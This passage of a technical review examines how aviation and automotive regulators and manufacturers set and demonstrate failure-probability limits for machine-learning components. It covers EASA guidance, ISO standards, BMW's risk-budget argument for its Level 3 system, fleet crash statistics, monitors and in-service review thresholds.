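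| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours for a 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 billion |

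The last column is calculated with the rule of three. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would collect enough hours for a major condition in one year, but would need 100 years for a hazardous one.

Pai explains that engineers apply the numerical limit only to hardware and use the assurance level to decide how hard to look for development errors. Leaving software errors out of the fault tree has the same effect on the total as giving them a probability of zero. Pai expects regulators to require both an assurance level and a numerical limit for learned components.

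### Where aviation rules stand in 2026

In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says that when a safety assessment is quantitative, performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each failure mode. The applicant lists the ways the component can fail, measures its error rates, adds a margin for the difference between errors in testing and in use, and then works out how post-processing changes the result. Pai's derivation for the runway-sign detector follows a similar path. EASA warns that such error rates are averages, and acknowledges in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is still difficult.

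The concept paper treats uncertainty differently from the Bayesian methods. It uses "epistemic" for gaps in the training data or in the description of the operating conditions, and relies on a controlled learning process to address them. A short test affects the probability only through the margin and the general requirement for a conservative estimate. The safety-assessment objectives don't specify a confidence level.

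EASA will initially accept only applications whose learned components are below levels A and B, because experience is limited and there are no agreed methods for the most critical uses. Direct testing also stops being practical at about this boundary, since level C corresponds to 300,000 failure-free test hours and level B to 30 million.

Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA describes its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the notice appeared in November 2025 as the first part of a two-stage proposal. A proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) says that it adds reinforcement learning and operations in which the human user may be absent.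 In a September conference paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still listed both documents as proposals and said that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for particular domains.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. They define a machine-learning constituent as one or more models together with the data processing those models need, which engineers assess as a single entity (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE is targeting mid-2027 for the supporting information and an analysis of what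 reinforcement learning would require.

The FAA's existing guidance for large airliners supplies the limits in the table, but it doesn't explain how to show that a neural network meets them. The FAA has sponsored research on a different approach, based on structured arguments. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a hypothetical system at level A, which EASA excludes for now. The report carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy.

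### Three standards for road vehicles

Car makers work with three overlapping standards. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3), where higher numbers are worse. They then use a table to convert these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the table that is equivalent to adding the three numbers. A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Lower sums give "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough.

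As in aviation, only hardware has to meet a failure rate, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. Werling and colleagues argue that the standard's approach to other errors, fixing every one that engineers find, doesn't suit perception. No current system can detect every pedestrian within 50 meters and place each one to within a meter, so more testing will always turn up another violation.

Under ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, developers set a criterion for acceptable risk and then derive validation targets from it. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles for choosing the criterion. One, a positive risk balance, requires the system to prevent more harm than it causes. Another, minimum endogenous mortality, ties the limit to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Werling and colleagues calculate that this principle allows about 10⁻⁵ deaths per year, or 2.5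 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for a car driven 400 hours a year. Driving twice as much would halve the hourly limit, whereas a comparison with human drivers doesn't depend on annual use.

A function with a low rating under ISO 26262 can still require a risk assessment under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm give the example of a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. They rate the function QM because the driver remains responsible, but they rate the hazard S2 and C2, which is high enough for ISO 21448 to require an assessment of the remaining risk.

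The third standard, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts the other two to machine learning and focuses on data and development tools. It assumes that engineers have already converted the vehicle's limit into error rates for the learned component. According to Werling and colleagues, none of the three explains how to do this for a car that drives itself without the driver watching. ISO 21448 recommends the step but is vague about the method, and ISO 26262 does not provide for a component that is expected to make occasional errors.

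### BMW's release argument

BMW had to fill this gap for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Werling and colleagues start from a positive risk balance, which means that for each level of injury, the system's rate multiplied by a safety factor must be lower than the rate for human drivers. Their illustrative accident statistics contain 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of driving, so the human rate for severe injury or worse is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

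Each hazardous scenario gets a share of the permitted risk, and engineers have three ways to stay within it. They can accept the risk if it is small enough. In one example, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead, which causes severe injuries at a rate of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour even if the car never reacts. That is 0.4% of the human rate, so no safeguard is needed. Engineers can also change the product, for example by dropping automatic lane changes if the sensors are unlikely to make them safe enough. Otherwise, they write a safety requirement and design the system to meet it.

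The scenario of a vehicle partly blocking the lane needs a safety requirement. It occurs about 0.02 times per hour, and a collision has an assumed 10% chance of killing someone. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the probability that the car fails to avoid the vehicle must be at most

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{0.02 \times 0.1} = 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

Testing this directly would take about two million encounters without a failure, so BMW instead uses the vote among camera, lidar and radar. But the example's own test results don't meet the target. Even if the sensors fail independently, the vote's failure probability is the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ calculated earlier, which is 22 times the limit. The paper hides this problem by misprinting the three miss probabilities as 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, a tenth of their correct values, which would give 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, well within the limit.

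If each sensor instead completed about 2,450 encounters without a miss, the estimate would fall to the limit. That is still a practical number of test-track runs, but the estimate would hold only if the sensors failed independently. A shared cause that blinded two sensors in one encounter in a million would by itself put the failure probability at twice the limit.

The simulation then covers details that a simple vote omits, such as late detection and braking distance. The first simulated injury rate for this scenario was more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios together, mainly because of the car's speed. The engineers rejected a lower general speed limit because drivers could then have used the system much less often. They also kept the delay that filters out brief false detections, because removing it would cause unnecessary braking. Limiting the car's speed relative to traffic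 in the next lane brought the risk within budget while keeping the system available.

Early in development, these simulations use a simple model of the planned software. Later, the engineers compare selected cases with the real vehicle, or run the actual software in a virtual one. They replace the cautious assumptions that contribute most to the estimated risk with measured data, and repeat the process until the total for all scenarios meets the criterion. This stopping rule favors optimistic errors, because a team looks hardest for mistakes while the estimate is too high. Werling and colleagues report that new data sometimes raised the estimate, which is some evidence that the team was not only looking for a lower number.

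The total also excludes software faults. BMW addresses these through the development process that ISO 26262 prescribes, and uses a separate fault tree for random hardware failures. Human accident statistics have no such exclusions, so the safety factor has to cover the crashes that software faults would cause.

Regulators approved the system, and the paper presents the framework as the basis for that approval, but it doesn't publish the evidence a reader would need to check the decision. Werling and colleagues say that they sacrificed realism in the examples, especially in the numbers, and that the real architecture is somewhat more complicated. They don't publish the safety factor, the actual sensor results or the total risk. They report that all parameters in the field are within expected norms, but give no figures. The paper is therefore good evidence that a manufacturer can organize a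 release around probabilities, but weak evidence about how safe this car is.

### What 270 million driverless miles can show

Counting crashes across a fleet avoids most of these modeling assumptions. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has driven 270 million miles with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Injury crashes are common enough for such a comparison. At an assumed three per million miles, human drivers on the same roads would have 810 in 270 million miles, and an 82% reduction would leave 146. Random variation in a count of 146 is about 16% either way at 95% confidence, so the reduction would be between 79% and 85%. Errors in choosing the comparable human drivers could easily shift the estimate by more than that.

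Deaths are much rarer. The benchmark that Zhao, Salako and colleagues used for road testing corresponds to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. The table gives the conclusion for each number of deaths the fleet might have caused over that distance.

| Deaths | 95% upper bound, relative to human rate | Chance of this count at the human rate | Chance at an 82% lower rate |
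|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.02 | 5% | 59% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 22% | 1% |

Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. It would still be useful evidence, because it is eleven times as likely at a death rate 82% below the human rate as at the human rate itself. One death would reduce that ratio to two, and two deaths would be more likely at the human rate.

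Showing directly that deaths are also down by 82% would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death. A fleet with exactly that reduction would average three deaths over that distance, so it would probably fail the test. An analyst could instead assume that deaths fall in proportion to injuries, but this assumption could be wrong because a car might avoid ordinary collisions very well and still have a rare fault that kills at high speed.

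A real fleet's miles would also come from many software versions and mostly from where the company chose to operate. A low average injury rate can therefore hide a weakness in conditions the cars rarely encounter, such as roadworks on a freeway.

BMW could not have used mileage to justify its first release. By the rule of three, showing that the system matched BMW's illustrative human rate of 10 deaths per billion hours would take 300 million hours without a death. If each car ran the system for 400 hours a year, 750,000 cars would have to drive for a year before approval. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap", and it is the main reason to build an estimate from components. Once a large fleet exists, its injury rate can show whether that estimate was badly wrong.

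### Numbers, arguments and monitors

Engineers disagree about how much a release decision should depend on these numbers. Werling and colleagues favor calculation because even approximate figures often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative analysis and give designers a target. But they accept Daniels and Tudor's objection for software faults, and say that no statistical method for validating software reliability has broad acceptance. They apply probabilities only to perception and control errors that remain after developers have done what the standards require.

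Others put a structured argument first. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Paul and colleagues, most of whom work at GE, build theirs on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't suit:

- *Intent* means that the specified behavior is what the aircraft and its users need.
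- *Correctness* means that the implementation behaves as specified in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity* means that anything in the implementation beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm.

Their example is a system that steers an aircraft to the center of the runway after touchdown, perhaps because the pilot is incapacitated. A neural network uses images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line and its heading relative to that line, and the autopilot steers. An earlier study had covered a level D system, whose failure would have only minor effects. The team assigned the new system to level A to test the argument on a harder case.

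The argument connects low-level evidence, such as accuracy and the choice of training data, to hazards for the whole aircraft. This can reveal problems that a single probability would not show. For example, a network could meet its target error rate even though the target was wrong or the training images contained no wet runways. But no real network estimates the center line correctly in every image, so the case for correctness has to state how large an error is acceptable and how often it may occur. At level A, that frequency is again a probability that testing can't confirm. Paul and colleagues say the approach needs further work before it is robust and practical across levels of criticality.

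A conventional monitor can avoid the problem by making the learned component less critical. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, a lane-keeping system could injure someone by turning the wheel violently. A simple limiter on steering force prevents this without perceiving the road, so engineers can develop it to ASIL D by established methods. The remaining errors are gentle enough for an attentive driver to correct, so one failure per 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and field tests can demonstrate that rate.

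This works because the limiter can recognize a dangerous command from the command alone. Checking the command can't reveal that a camera has missed a pedestrian, because driving straight ahead is normally safe. To catch that error, the monitor needs its own view of the road, which BMW's three safety channels get from neural networks. The car's safety then depends on these channels rather than on the software that normally drives it, so it still depends on machine learning.

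EASA's guidance calls for a monitor that detects inputs outside the operational design domain. According to the guidance, this is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings. Even a good monitor adds failures of its own, as the flight-control example showed. If a learned component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000, the rate of undetected dangerous errors is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers have to measure the monitor's miss rate on the component's actual errors, because the conditions that cause those errors may also make the monitor miss them.

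A simple monitor is the strongest option where one exists. For perception, testing can support the limits for minor and sometimes major failure conditions, and a structured argument can then show whether the tests covered the right operating conditions. For hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, neither testing nor a structured argument can currently justify relying on a single neural network, so other parts of the system have to provide most of the protection.

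### Choosing the figure that has to pass

A system with an uncertain failure probability can pass or fail depending on which figure the regulator compares with the limit. With the assumed limit of 0.02 per hour, the flight-control system passes on its point estimate (0.0180) and median (0.0189) but fails on its mean (0.0205) and 95th percentile (0.038).

The mean is a reasonable default. Aviation limits apply to an average probability, although that average is over flights and doesn't determine how to treat uncertainty in the estimate. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the posterior mean gives the expected harm. Means are also easy to budget because, for rare failures under an OR gate, they add up.

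Adding the upper percentiles of the parts' failure rates can overstate the same percentile for the system. Suppose a system stops if any of its 20 parts fails, and each part has failed once in 1,000 hours. With the Jeffreys prior, the 95th percentile for each part is 0.0039 per hour, and these add up to 0.078. If the failure rates are independent, the system's 95th percentile is 0.040. A regulator who wants a percentile should therefore apply it to the top event.

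The mean can conceal how little testing was done. With a uniform prior, a component with no failures in 5,000 trials and one with 40 failures in 205,000 trials both have a mean of 0.0002, but their 95th percentiles are 0.0006 and 0.00025, respectively. The first component's mean also depends almost entirely on the prior.

The runway-sign detector's limit is 0.0002 missed signs per approach. The choice of rule determines how long the test is and what kinds of mistake regulators will make. The table assumes that the detector must complete the whole test without a miss.

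| Rule | Approaches needed | Chance that a detector at twice the limit passes | Chance that one at a quarter of the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, Jeffreys prior | 2,500 | 37% | 88% |
| Mean, uniform prior | 5,000 | 14% | 78% |
| Highest mean, imprecise beta model with *s* = 2 | 10,000 | 2% | 61% |
| 95% upper bound | 15,000 | 0.2% | 47% |
| 99.9% upper bound | 34,500 | 0.0001% | 18% |

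The strict rules reject many good detectors because they allow no misses. A longer test that allows one miss reduces this problem. At 95% confidence it would take about 23,700 approaches, and a detector whose miss probability is a quarter of the limit would pass 67% of the time. The developers must fix the permitted number of misses in advance. If they can extend the test whenever a miss occurs, the stated confidence no longer holds.

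A safety factor like BMW's is another way to add caution. It is easy to explain, but a fixed factor gives the same protection after 1,000 test runs as after a million, although the uncertainty differs greatly, whereas a percentile changes with the amount of evidence. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) takes the latter approach in a notice on AI. It asks developers to demonstrate performance targets with a confidence that matches the risk of failure, and it asks for safety cases that include the uncertainty in any risk figures.

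In aviation, the regulator sets the limit, and the applicant usually proposes the metrics and the evidence. Car makers have more freedom because ISO 21448 lets them choose among several principles of acceptable risk. Manufacturers benefit from a lenient prior, a favorable benchmark or a low percentile, and each is easier to defend after the results are known. A regulator can remove much of the temptation to make these choices by agreeing with the manufacturer on the prior, benchmark, percentile and test conditions before testing starts.

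### Revising the case in service

In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to decide before approval which data the aircraft will record, and to set target values, alarm thresholds and evaluation periods. The applicant can then update the original safety assessment with experience from service. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI-based traffic detection system that EASA thought it might certify early in 2026, with this kind of continuous assessment in service.

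An alarm threshold involves the same compromise as the original test. Suppose the operator of the runway-sign detector reviews every 10,000 approaches and investigates if it finds six or more misses. A detector exactly at its limit would average two misses per review and trigger an investigation in 1.7% of reviews. The first review after a change would have a 93% chance of detecting it if the failure probability had risen to five times the limit, but a 21% chance if it had doubled. Detecting smaller changes reliably requires reviewing more approaches or accepting more false alarms.

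Field data can also justify relaxing restrictions. If a detector entered service after 15,000 successful approaches and completed another 135,000 without a miss, the 95% upper bound on its miss probability per approach would fall from 0.0002 to 0.00002. That would support a stricter claim for the same software version in the same conditions, but not for airports with different signs or for the next retrained version.

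All of this requires someone to notice the failures. A false alarm in the cockpit is obvious, but a missed sign produces no alert, and if a vigilant pilot stops in time there may be no incident to report. An operator who counted only reported incidents could therefore overestimate the detector's reliability. Comparing each aircraft's recorded position with a map of the airport's signs would show when the detector should have given a warning but did not.
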